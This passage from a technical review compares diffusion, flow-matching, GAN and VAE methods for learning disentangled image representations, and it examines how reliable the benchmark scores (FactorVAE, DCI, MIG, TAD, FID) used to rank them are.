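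On Shapes3D, DisDiff reached a FactorVAE score of 0.902 and a DCI disentanglement of 0.723, which fell to 0.653 and 0.414 without the extra loss. This loss adjusts only the decoder. When Yang and colleagues used it to adjust the encoder as well, DCI disentanglement fell to 0.026, probably because the encoder could no longer learn to support reconstruction.

### EncDiff and the role of architecture

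A year later, *Diffusion Model with Cross Attention as an Inductive Bias for Disentanglement* (Yang, Lan and colleagues, 2024) dropped the extra loss. In its model, EncDiff, an encoder outputs 20 numbers, a separate small network turns each number into a token, and the tokens enter the denoiser through cross-attention. The encoder and denoiser train together on the denoising loss alone. The table gives the Shapes3D scores of EncDiff and three altered versions.

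| Version | FactorVAE score | DCI disentanglement |
|---|---|---|
| EncDiff | 0.999 | 0.969 |
| Each token taken directly from the encoder as a vector | 0.999 | 0.900 |
| Scaling and shifting instead of cross-attention | 0.911 | 0.637 |
| Plain decoder instead of diffusion | 0.537 | 0.178 |

Yang and colleagues attribute the disentanglement to two inductive biases. The first is an information limit that varies with the noise level, which they compare to a VAE whose KL penalty gradually relaxes during training. The second is cross-attention, which lets each location in the image use the tokens relevant to it. In the trained model, different tokens attended to different regions, such as the wall and the floor of a Shapes3D room.

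The separate small networks may also help determine the axes of the code. A learned matrix at the start of a network can compensate for any rotation of the code, but these small networks cannot, because each token depends on only one of the 20 numbers. This makes some axes easier to use than others, but it does not guarantee the right ones, since later layers can still combine information from several tokens.

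Cross-attention does not improve disentanglement in every design. In DisDiff, replacing scaling and shifting with cross-attention lowered DCI disentanglement from 0.723 to 0.591. Each correction in DisDiff depends on a single token, so the attention layer has only one token to attend to.

*Disentangling Disentangled Representations* (Jun, Park and colleagues, 2024) returned to explicit aids. Its method, DyGA, anchors the latent variables to Gaussian clusters to draw boundaries between attributes in the latent space. The denoiser is usually a U-Net, a network that first shrinks its feature maps and then enlarges them. Skip connections carry fine detail from the first half to the second, so the network can work without some of the information in the code. DyGA also modifies the U-Net with "Skip Dropout" so that it works better with the encoder.

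### Realistic recombinations as a training signal

The demand for realism can itself separate factors. Jung, Lee and Hong (2025), in *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias*, built a method around this idea:

1. The encoder turns two images into sets of latent vectors.
2. The program builds a mixed code, taking each latent vector from one image or the other at random.
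3. A diffusion decoder makes a composite image from the mixed code.
4. A second diffusion model, trained beforehand on the same dataset and then frozen, indicates how to make the composite more realistic, and the encoder adjusts accordingly.
5. The encoder reads the composite, and a consistency loss rewards a result closer to the mixed code than to the codes of other images.

The method resembles DAVA but replaces the discriminator with a frozen diffusion model. If one latent vector held an object's colour and half of its shape, and another held the other half, mixing codes from a cube and a ball would produce a broken shape, which the diffusion model would penalise. The method also uses a consistency loss, because otherwise the composite images could look realistic without reflecting the code.

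| Losses used on Shapes3D | FactorVAE score | DCI disentanglement |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising only | 0.492 | 0.175 |
| Denoising and realism | 0.597 | 0.224 |
| Denoising and consistency | 0.769 | 0.597 |
| All three | 1.000 | 0.887 |

Adding the realism loss to the other two raised DCI disentanglement by 0.29, whereas a conflict between realism and disentanglement would be expected to lower it. In the main comparison, the average score over ten runs was lower, at 0.837, but still above the 0.723 of DisDiff, which has the same encoder and decoder architecture. On MPI3D, the score was 0.458, compared with 0.337 for DisDiff.

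The mixing rule has to suit the factors. A face has exactly one hair colour, so a mixed code should contain one value for each attribute, whereas objects in a scene can be combined freely. When Jung and colleagues applied the rule for objects to the attributes of Shapes3D, DCI disentanglement fell to 0.127. The method also assumes that every combination of factor values can occur. If some combination never occurs, the realism loss may penalise a correctly disentangled code.

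### Flow matching and the scores of 2026

Chi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching*, kept EncDiff's encoder design and cross-attention but trained the network to estimate velocities instead of noise. They also added a penalty. At each location, an attention layer divides the predicted velocity $v$ among the tokens:

$$v^{(i)} = a_i \odot v, \qquad \sum_i a_i = 1$$

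where $a_i$ is the map of token $i$'s shares. The penalty is the average squared cosine between the components $v^{(i)}$ and $v^{(j)}$ of different tokens. Take two locations with velocities of equal size. If two tokens each get half of both, the squared cosine is 1. If the first token gets 90% of one location and 10% of the other, and the second token gets the reverse, it is about 0.05.

Since all shares are positive, the penalty reaches zero only when no location belongs to two tokens. This suits wall colour and floor colour, which affect different regions. But an object's shape and colour affect the same pixels, so there is no obvious reason the penalty would separate the right factors.

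The table gives the scores from the paper's first version, posted in February 2026. "F" is the FactorVAE score and "DCI" is DCI disentanglement. MPI3D-toy is the version of MPI3D with simple renderings.

| Method | Cars3D F | Cars3D DCI | Shapes3D F | Shapes3D DCI | MPI3D-toy F | MPI3D-toy DCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVA (VAE) | 0.940 | 0.230 | 0.820 | 0.780 | 0.410 | 0.300 |
| SeFa (GAN) | 0.873 | 0.243 | 0.951 | 0.525 | 0.523 | 0.318 |
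| DisCo (GAN) | 0.855 | 0.271 | 0.877 | 0.708 | 0.371 | 0.292 |
| DisDiff | 0.976 | 0.232 | 0.902 | 0.723 | 0.617 | 0.337 |
| EncDiff | 0.948 | 0.357 | 0.999 | 0.952 | 0.862 | 0.629 |
| DyGA | 0.846 | 0.307 | 0.958 | 0.833 | 0.732 | 0.535 |
| Flow matching, no penalty | 0.944 | 0.414 | 0.999 | 0.961 | 0.745 | 0.571 |
| Flow matching with penalty | 0.964 | 0.431 | 1.000 | 0.973 | 0.907 | 0.649 |

A later revision reports 0.931 and 0.710 on MPI3D-toy, far above the best GAN method, SeFa (0.523 and 0.318), and the best VAE, DAVA (0.410 and 0.300).

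The lead over EncDiff is much less certain. EncDiff's paper reports a DCI disentanglement score of 0.685 on MPI3D, higher than the 0.649 in the first version of the flow paper. The flow paper's first version used ten tokens and the revision lists 20, which may account for part of the later gain. Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2026) retrained EncDiff with both numbers of tokens in *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning*. Going from ten to 20 raised its two MPI3D-toy scores from 0.805 to 0.899 and from 0.627 to 0.670.

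On CelebA, Chi and colleagues measured attribute alignment and realism in the same models:

| Method | TAD | FID |
|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | 0.148 ± 0.031 | 97.6 ± 1.8 |
| DisDiff | 0.305 ± 0.010 | 18.2 ± 2.1 |
| EncDiff | 0.638 ± 0.008 | 14.8 ± 2.3 |
| DyGA | 0.954 ± 0.024 | 12.0 ± 1.2 |
| Flow matching with penalty | 1.154 ± 0.089 | 8.1 ± 0.2 |

TAD rose and FID fell from each method to the next. If disentanglement reduces realism, the reduction was too small to cancel the gains from better models. The table does not show how a single model responds to stronger pressure towards disentanglement. Chi and colleagues chose the largest penalty weight that did not make the images worse, so their results would not reveal a trade-off at higher weights.

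The table also contains no GANs. IB-GAN and the plain GAN in the ID-GAN experiments both had FIDs below 8.1 on CelebA. FIDs from different studies are only roughly comparable, but nothing here suggests that flow matching's advantage in disentanglement came from producing more realistic images than a GAN.

### Image quality with and without a structured code

A more direct test compares a flow model with a version of itself that also learns a structured code. Sumba, Balsells-Rodas and Li (2026), in *Structured Coupling for Flow Matching*, put the code into the starting point of the flow. An ordinary flow starts from pure noise, but in their model, SCFM, the first few numbers of the starting point are a code $z$ and the rest are noise. During training, an encoder computes the $z$ at the start of each path from the image at its end. To generate a new image, SCFM draws $z$ from a learned prior,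 a mixture of Gaussians.

In SCFM, a β-VAE or β-TCVAE loss shapes the code, and the flow loss treats the code as fixed. The axes therefore come from the VAE loss, much as in ID-GAN, although SCFM uses a single network as both encoder and flow. With the β-TCVAE loss, SCFM reached a DCI disentanglement of 0.357 on Cars3D and 0.828 on Shapes3D, compared with published scores of 0.140 and 0.613 for an ordinary β-TCVAE. EncDiff scored higher than SCFM on Shapes3D.

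Adding the structured code did not make the images less realistic, as measured by FID. On CIFAR-10, FID was 2.117 with the code and 2.137 without it. On ImageNet at 128×128 pixels, it was 17.2 with the code and 26.3 for a comparable model without labels. A model that received the true class labels also scored 17.2, so the code may have partly substituted for labels.

SCFM is also larger than the models it was compared with. On ImageNet it has 1.1 billion parameters instead of 675 million, and one pass through the network takes 2.6 times as much computation. The extra size and computation could explain part of the gain. Sumba and colleagues measured disentanglement and FID on different datasets with separately trained models, so their experiment shows that a structured code need not harm realism, but it doesn't show that the code on ImageNet was disentangled.

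### Reconstruction and disentanglement during training

Rasal and colleagues found that reconstruction can improve much faster than disentanglement while a model trains. They trained a small diffusion autoencoder on Shapes3D with 25 random seeds and tracked both throughout. In some runs, both improved gradually. In others, reconstruction was nearly at its best after 576,000 of the three million training images, while disentanglement lagged far behind. All the runs ended with similar reconstruction, but those in which it had improved quickly ended less disentangled.

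The U-Net's skip connections were suspected of limiting disentanglement because they let the denoiser restore details without using the code. Removing them improved disentanglement but made reconstruction substantially worse, so this network did have a trade-off between the two, caused by a shortcut in its architecture. Training only on very noisy images also gave fairly strong disentanglement early in training, but reconstruction was poor.

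Their remedy, SteeringDRL, replaces the skip connections with gates that start almost closed and can open during training. It also begins with less noisy images, widening the range of noise over the first 32,000 steps, and gives noisier images more weight in the loss. The table shows the effect on EncDiff with ten tokens on Shapes3D, over ten seeds.

| Version | FactorVAE score | DCI disentanglement | MIG |
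|---|---|---|---|
| EncDiff | 0.921 ± 0.093 | 0.828 ± 0.099 | 0.218 ± 0.087 |
| EncDiff with the new noise weights | 0.971 ± 0.056 | 0.932 ± 0.077 | 0.399 ± 0.102 |
| SteeringDRL | 0.991 ± 0.017 | 0.926 ± 0.043 | 0.353 ± 0.056 |

The new weights alone account for most of the gain in the averages. The other changes mainly make the results more consistent from seed to seed. With 20 tokens, SteeringDRL raised EncDiff's DCI disentanglement on Cars3D from 0.258 to 0.624. On MPI3D-toy, it raised DCI disentanglement only from 0.670 to 0.690, and the FactorVAE score fell from 0.899 to 0.870.

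The larger networks in these tests did not split into two groups. Ordinary EncDiff followed the reconstruction-first path, and SteeringDRL moved it towards the more gradual path without harming the final reconstruction. On ClevrTex, a dataset of textured objects, a version that separates objects improved segmentation and realism. The FID of scenes composed from recombined object codes fell from 43 to 27.

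Karras and colleagues suspected that, in GANs, the fastest way to get good images can leave the code entangled. The diffusion runs show a similar pattern without a discriminator. If the same thing happened in GANs, it would not have been specific to the adversarial loss.

### What differs besides the loss

The GAN scores in these comparisons are old. The figures for SeFa and DisCo in the flow matching table match those that Ren and colleagues published in 2021 to three decimal places. DisDiff and EncDiff list the same DCI score for InfoGAN-CR, 0.478 on Shapes3D. The comparisons therefore set new diffusion and flow models against GANs that nobody has retuned for five years. Retuning might raise the GAN scores, since better settings alone had closed InfoGAN's gap to FactorVAE on one score.

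The encoders differ too. EncDiff and the flow matching model train an encoder jointly with the generator on real images, and the benchmark scores measure how well this encoder recovers the factors. The encoders used to score SeFa and DisCo were trained afterwards, on images from a finished GAN. Part of the gap in scores may therefore reflect better encoders rather than better control over the generated images. As evidence of control, the diffusion and flow papers mostly show examples made by swapping one token between two images.

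Vector codes can hold more information than the single numbers used by most GANs and VAEs. DisDiff and the method of Jung and colleagues use vector codes and reduce them with PCA before scoring. The extra capacity cannot explain EncDiff's result, since EncDiff scored higher with 20 single numbers than with vectors. Network size is another difference. EncDiff has 42 million parameters, more than ten times as many as the InfoGAN-CR that Nie and colleagues tested, though slightly fewer than their Info-StyleGAN.

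The flow matching model still relies indirectly on a discriminator, because it works on images compressed by a frozen VQ-GAN, an autoencoder trained partly with an adversarial loss. One version of DisDiff works directly on pixels, which gives a partial check on whether compression is necessary. On Shapes3D, this version reached a DCI disentanglement of 0.655, against 0.723 for the best version on compressed images, so compression helped but was not essential.

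A clean test would change only the loss. EncDiff's plain decoder comes close. It replaces the denoising loss with a squared reconstruction error, and DCI disentanglement drops from 0.969 to 0.178. But that version also lacks half of the U-Net and starts from a learned constant instead of a noisy image, and it compares diffusion with ordinary reconstruction rather than with a GAN. The flow model without its penalty differs from EncDiff mainly in predicting velocities instead of noise, and it scored higher on some measures and lower on others. Rasal and colleagues' new noise weights provide the cleanest test because they change only the loss, but both versions are diffusion models.

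Ren and colleagues instead held the search method fixed and applied DisCo to a GAN, a VAE and a normalizing flow. It worked well on the GAN and the VAE and less well on the flow. The three generators differed in architecture as well as in training, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss either, but it gives no sign that adversarial training makes factors unusually hard to find.

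Models trained with nearly the same loss can differ widely in disentanglement. When trained on Shapes3D with only a denoising loss, the autoencoder of Jung and colleagues had a DCI disentanglement score of 0.175, DisDiff 0.414 and EncDiff 0.969. Much of EncDiff's advantage over GANs may therefore come from its encoder, tokens and cross-attention, which a GAN could also use. None of these studies compares denoising and adversarial losses on that design at equal size and with equal tuning.

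## How far the scores can be trusted

Even if a GAN and a diffusion model had the same design and equal tuning, they would still have to be compared by their scores. Besides the models, those scores depend on who trained the baseline, which metric the researchers chose and how they read codes from the images.

### The same baseline in different papers

β-VAE's FactorVAE score on dSprites differs across three papers. Lin and colleagues give 0.63, which they copied from the 2018 preprint of IB-GAN. Jeon and colleagues reported 0.69 when they published IB-GAN in 2021, using the VAE design and settings of Locatello and colleagues. Nie and colleagues, who also used Locatello and colleagues' code, got 0.71 with β = 6 after a grid search.

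In *From Core to Detail*, Galperin and Köthe (2026) trained the same VAEs again with settings from the literature. The table gives the FactorVAE scores on dSprites.

| Baseline | Lin and colleagues | Jeon and colleagues | Nie and colleagues | Galperin and Köthe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| FactorVAE | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

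Random seeds could explain much of the variation in β-VAE's scores. The standard deviation between runs is about 0.1 in the three GAN papers. If each average came from ten runs, the gap between 0.63 and 0.71 would be just under two standard errors.

The β-TCVAE row matters more. IB-GAN's score stayed at 0.80, but its lead over β-TCVAE falls from 0.18 with the preprint's β-TCVAE score of 0.62 to 0.01 with the published score of 0.79. InfoGAN-CR's lead over β-TCVAE also shrinks, from 0.26 to 0.09. GANs can also be underrated when used as baselines. Jeon and colleagues built their InfoGAN from a subset of IB-GAN's parts, and it scored far below the InfoGAN that Lin and colleagues retrained.

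Copied numbers can also contain errors. Lin and colleagues list the older InfoGAN score as 0.59 ± 0.70, but a score between 0 and 1 cannot vary that much. The 0.70 is probably a misprint for 0.07.

Researchers also compute the FactorVAE score in different ways. VAEs often have ten latent variables for the five factors of dSprites and leave some unused. An unused variable barely changes from image to image, so dividing it by its standard deviation leaves mostly noise, and the variable can receive votes at random. Kim and Mnih therefore remove unused variables first. Galperin and Köthe remove those with a standard deviation below 0.05 and use batches of 64 images instead of Kim and Mnih's 100.

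Lin and colleagues objected that the number of remaining variables can change the score. For FactorVAE on the teapot images, they counted only as many variables as there are factors. Suppose each of five factors receives 20% of the votes, and the votes for rotation are split between two variables, 12% and 8%. The model scores 1 under the usual rule, which assigns both variables to rotation, but 0.92 under Lin and colleagues' rule, which drops the variable with 8%.

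### One factor on two latent variables

Different scores can also rank the same models differently. Galperin and Köthe developed entropy-ordered flows, which are normalizing flows with Gresele and colleagues' orthogonality penalty. Cunningham and colleagues had applied this penalty to normalizing flows in 2022, but only on low-dimensional synthetic data. Galperin and Köthe estimate the penalty from one random column of the Jacobian per image, which reduces the computation enough to use it on images. After training, they sort the latent variables by how strongly the images vary along each one.

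The table gives their results on Shapes3D, from three or four runs per model. λ is the weight of the penalty. AnnealedVAE is a VAE whose code is allowed to hold more and more information during training.

| Model | MIG | DCI disentanglement | FactorVAE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy-ordered flow, λ = 1 | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Entropy-ordered flow, λ = 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| FactorVAE | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.73 |
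| β-TCVAE | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| β-VAE | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| AnnealedVAE | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.68 |

A different model leads on each score. The flow with λ = 1 has the highest DCI disentanglement but trails three of the VAEs on MIG. Galperin and Köthe attribute this to the three colour factors. Each has ten hues evenly spaced around the colour circle, which the flow represents with two latent variables.

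Suppose one variable records the cosine of the hue's angle and the other the sine. Ten equally common hues have an entropy of $\log_2 10 = 3.32$ bits. The cosine takes six different values, since most hues share theirs with a hue on the opposite side of the circle, and it provides 2.52 bits about the hue. The sine takes five values and provides 2.32 bits. The gap for this factor is

$$\frac{2.52 - 2.32}{3.32} = 0.06$$

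Together the two variables determine the hue exactly, and neither affects anything else. Both get a perfect DCI disentanglement score, and the FactorVAE score counts either one as correct for the hue. But MIG uses the gap between the information that the best and second-best variables carry about the hue, so the pair scores almost as low as if neither had captured it. Even if the three Shapes3D factors other than hue each had their own variable and a gap of 1, MIG would be only 0.53.

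The low MIG here comes partly from the factor itself, since hue forms a closed loop, like rotation on dSprites. Someone who wants one slider per property may still count the pair of latent variables that encodes hue as a flaw. Entanglement between factors also lowers MIG, and the score alone does not distinguish the two cases.

The disagreement also appears in VAEs and diffusion autoencoders. *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) reports a FactorVAE score of 0.77, a DCI score of 0.67 and a MIG of 0.04 for an ordinary VAE on Shapes3D. On the same dataset, the diffusion autoencoders of Rasal and colleagues had average FactorVAE scores between 0.88 and 1.00, but MIGs of only 0.2 to 0.4.

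Scores seem to agree better when the models are all of the same kind. Among the 76 InfoGAN-CR models that Lin and colleagues trained, ModelCentrality, which is based on the FactorVAE score, correlated closely with all the other scores. Comparing GANs, VAEs and flows is harder, because each kind of model may arrange the same information differently.

Averaging several scores still requires choosing which ones to include, and that choice can change the ranking. *Variational decomposition autoencoding improves disentanglement of latent representations* (2026) ranks models by their mean rank on four scores, one from each of four families. It leaves out the Modularity score, partly because its chance level is high. In the Shapes3D table above, the flow with λ = 1, β-TCVAE and β-VAE tie on mean rank over the three scores. The flow comes first if MIG is dropped, and β-VAE comes first if DCI disentanglement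 is dropped.

### Dependent factors and small samples

*Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) identifies another problem. When the true factors depend on one another, scores do not distinguish how well one factor predicts another from how well the code separates the factors.

Suppose that, for the photographs of cows and camels, one latent variable records the animal and another the background, with no errors. The second variable provides 1 bit about the background, but the first also provides 0.53 bits because the animal usually matches the background. MIG is therefore 0.47, even though the code is perfect. This problem does not arise on dSprites and Shapes3D, where all combinations of factors are equally common, but it would arise on photographs even if someone had labelled every factor.

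The same study found that DCI disentanglement and MIG need at least about 500 samples for a reliable estimate. Scores based on simple correlations between factors and latent variables worked with fewer, but they can give false positives when a code has many variables and the sample is small, because some variables will match a factor by chance.

### Encoders and vector-valued codes

Most scores, unlike MIG-gen, evaluate an encoder, which is often an added component in a GAN. In Nie and colleagues' Info-StyleGAN, the encoder shares all but its last layer with the discriminator, so the same features have to serve two tasks.

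IB-GAN's generator makes images from the variables $r$, but no network estimates $r$ directly from an image. Jeon and colleagues therefore estimate the input $z$ from the image first, then pass that estimate through the small encoder that turns $z$ into $r$. An error in the first step carries over into the second, so IB-GAN's score could understate how well its generator separates the factors. A VAE computes its code from the image in one step, with an encoder trained on real images.

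Diffusion models raise a different difficulty, because the usual scores require one number per latent variable and many of these models use a vector for each factor. Rasal and colleagues score EncDiff and their own method on the single numbers that the encoder produces, before these are turned into vectors. DisDiff and the method of Jung and colleagues have no such numbers, so PCA is applied to their vectors before scoring.

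Reducing each vector to one number with PCA can change the MIG. Suppose a model stores the cosine and sine of a hue in one vector, and PCA keeps only one of them, say the cosine. The sine no longer counts as the second most informative number, so the gap for hue rises from 0.06 to 0.76. The model still holds the same information, so its higher MIG comes from grouping the two numbers. MIG values for vector codes and for single numbers are therefore not directly comparable.

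### Settings chosen with the true factors

Lin and colleagues say that researchers typically choose the settings that score best on a dataset with known factors. They did this in their main comparison, for both FactorVAE and the GANs. They also point out that a method with more settings to search can score higher because of the search alone.

Jeon and colleagues searched values of β between 0 and 1 for IB-GAN and reported the best average, which came from β = 0.141 on dSprites and 0.071 on Color-dSprites. Reporting the best average favours IB-GAN even if β makes no difference. With ten seeds and a standard deviation of 0.07, each average has a standard error of about 0.02. If ten values of β were equally good, the best of their averages would be about 0.03 too high. That is larger than the 0.01 by which IB-GAN leads β-TCVAE or trails FactorVAE.

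The number of latent variables can also give a model information about the true factors. InfoGAN-CR had five codes for the five factors of dSprites, while the FactorVAE models it was compared with had ten. A user with unlabelled photographs would not know how many codes to use.

To tune the VAEs for their face experiments without labels, Galperin and Köthe counted the features that reappeared when training started from another seed. For each pair of trained models, they compared the directions in which the latent variables change the pixels, averaging over 256 photographs, and matched the variables that agreed best. They counted a feature as stable if the mean squared cosine between its two directions was at least 0.5. Their flow with λ = 1 had 121 stable features out of 2,352 per pair of runs. FactorVAE had about 16 out of 32, and an ordinary flow had none.

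Galperin and Köthe's checks show how easily a count of stable features can go wrong. Flows without layers that mix the variables seemed to have about 1,830 stable features, but most of these were single pixels, which appear in every run. When they randomly rotated the latent spaces of two models, a simpler version of their measure still found 527 stable features, while the version they adopted found none.

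### Attribute scores for photographs

Photographs have no list of true factors, so researchers substitute labelled attributes. The total AUROC difference (TAD), which several diffusion papers report for CelebA, uses 40 yes-or-no labels such as "smiling". Galperin and Köthe compute it as follows:

1. For every attribute and every latent variable, they compute the AUROC, the probability that a random image with the attribute has a higher value than a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and the direction of the variable does not matter.
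2. They keep an attribute only if its best latent variable reaches 0.75 and the attribute is nearly independent of the other 39.
3. For each remaining attribute, they subtract the second-best AUROC from the best, and they add up the differences.

An attribute with a best AUROC of 0.90 and a second-best of 0.65 contributes 0.25 to TAD. If the best were 0.74, it would contribute nothing. TAD is a sum, so it can exceed 1, and a score of 1 may come from only four attributes. As with MIG, an attribute that two variables share equally adds almost nothing. TAD also excludes anything unlabelled and the correlated attributes that are hardest to separate.

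| Model | TAD on CelebA |
|---|---|
| Entropy-ordered flow, λ = 0.1 | 1.00 ± 0.01 |
| Entropy-ordered flow, λ = 1 | 0.72 ± 0.01 |
| FactorVAE | 0.72 ± 0.12 |
| PCA | 0.52 |
| β-VAE | 0.46 ± 0.03 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.44 ± 0.01 |
| Ordinary flow | 0.00 ± 0.00 |

PCA scored higher than β-VAE and β-TCVAE, although it can only find straight directions in pixel space. The entropy-ordered flow with λ = 0.1 also scored higher than the other version, although it was less stable, with only 25 stable features.

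The same baselines again have different scores in different papers, this time by a factor of about five. FactorVAE has a TAD of 0.72 in Galperin and Köthe's paper and 0.148 in the flow matching comparison by Chi and colleagues. β-VAE has 0.46 in Galperin and Köthe's paper and 0.088 in the comparison by Uppal and colleagues. Galperin and Köthe cropped the faces tightly, shrank them to 28×28 pixels and tuned the VAEs, which may explain part of the difference. The flow matching model's TAD of 1.154 is therefore good evidence that it outperforms the other models in its own table, but not that it outperforms the entropy-ordered flow, which scored 1.00.

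*Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* (2025), a benchmark for video and other sequences, evaluates both whether an edit changes the intended factor and whether it leaves the others unchanged. The paper acknowledges that measures combining the two can be hard to interpret.

### What FID leaves out

FID compares only the means and covariances of image features. Suppose one feature is +1 for faces with glasses and −1 for faces without, and half of the real photographs show glasses. The feature has mean 0 and variance 1. A generator whose values follow a standard normal distribution has the same mean and variance, so on this feature alone its FID would be zero. But about two thirds of its faces would fall between having glasses and not having them.

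The sampling method also affects the score. Galperin and Köthe drew images from the same trained flows in two ways. FID was 34.7 when they used all 2,352 latent variables and then removed noise from the images. It improved to 24.0 when they sampled only the 200 most important variables and set the others to zero.

FID also depends on the number of images, because two finite sets from the same distribution differ by chance. For 2,048 features with variance 1, comparing 10,000 generated images with 20,000 real ones adds about 0.3 to the expected FID through the difference in means alone.

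None of this casts doubt on the largest differences, such as the gap of more than 100 points between IB-GAN and the VAEs on CelebA, but a difference of one or two points between papers is much weaker evidence.

FID is computed on random samples, while disentanglement is mainly useful for editing images. A generator can have an excellent FID and still produce a distorted face when a user changes one latent variable and reaches a rare combination of factors. To test for this, researchers would have to measure the realism of edited images separately.

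### Tests with people

If disentanglement is meant to give people usable controls, researchers can test whether people can use them. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (2021), Ross and colleagues proposed a task in which a person moves sliders, one per latent variable, until the generated image matches a target. The task should be difficult for someone who does not understand what the sliders do, or whose every correction disturbs another property. It does not require knowing the true factors, so it also works for photographs.

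They also ran simpler tests, in which people judged latent variables from latent traversals or example images. The models were an ordinary autoencoder, a VAE and a model whose latent variables were the true factors. The table gives the share of correct answers for two of these tests. Sinelines is another synthetic dataset.

| Test | Autoencoder | VAE | True factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, latent traversals | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
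| Sinelines, example images | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

The model with the true factors is perfectly disentangled by construction, but it did not come first in either test. People did significantly better with the autoencoder on Sinelines, and their results with the two models did not differ significantly on dSprites. Looking at one variable at a time therefore seems an unreliable way to recognise disentanglement, even in simple drawings.

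This weakens much of the evidence about GANs on photographs. That evidence consists of published traversals and, for Voynov and Babenko's directions, people's ratings of traversals. A slider test on photographs of faces, comparing a StyleGAN, a VAE and a diffusion model, would measure control more directly.
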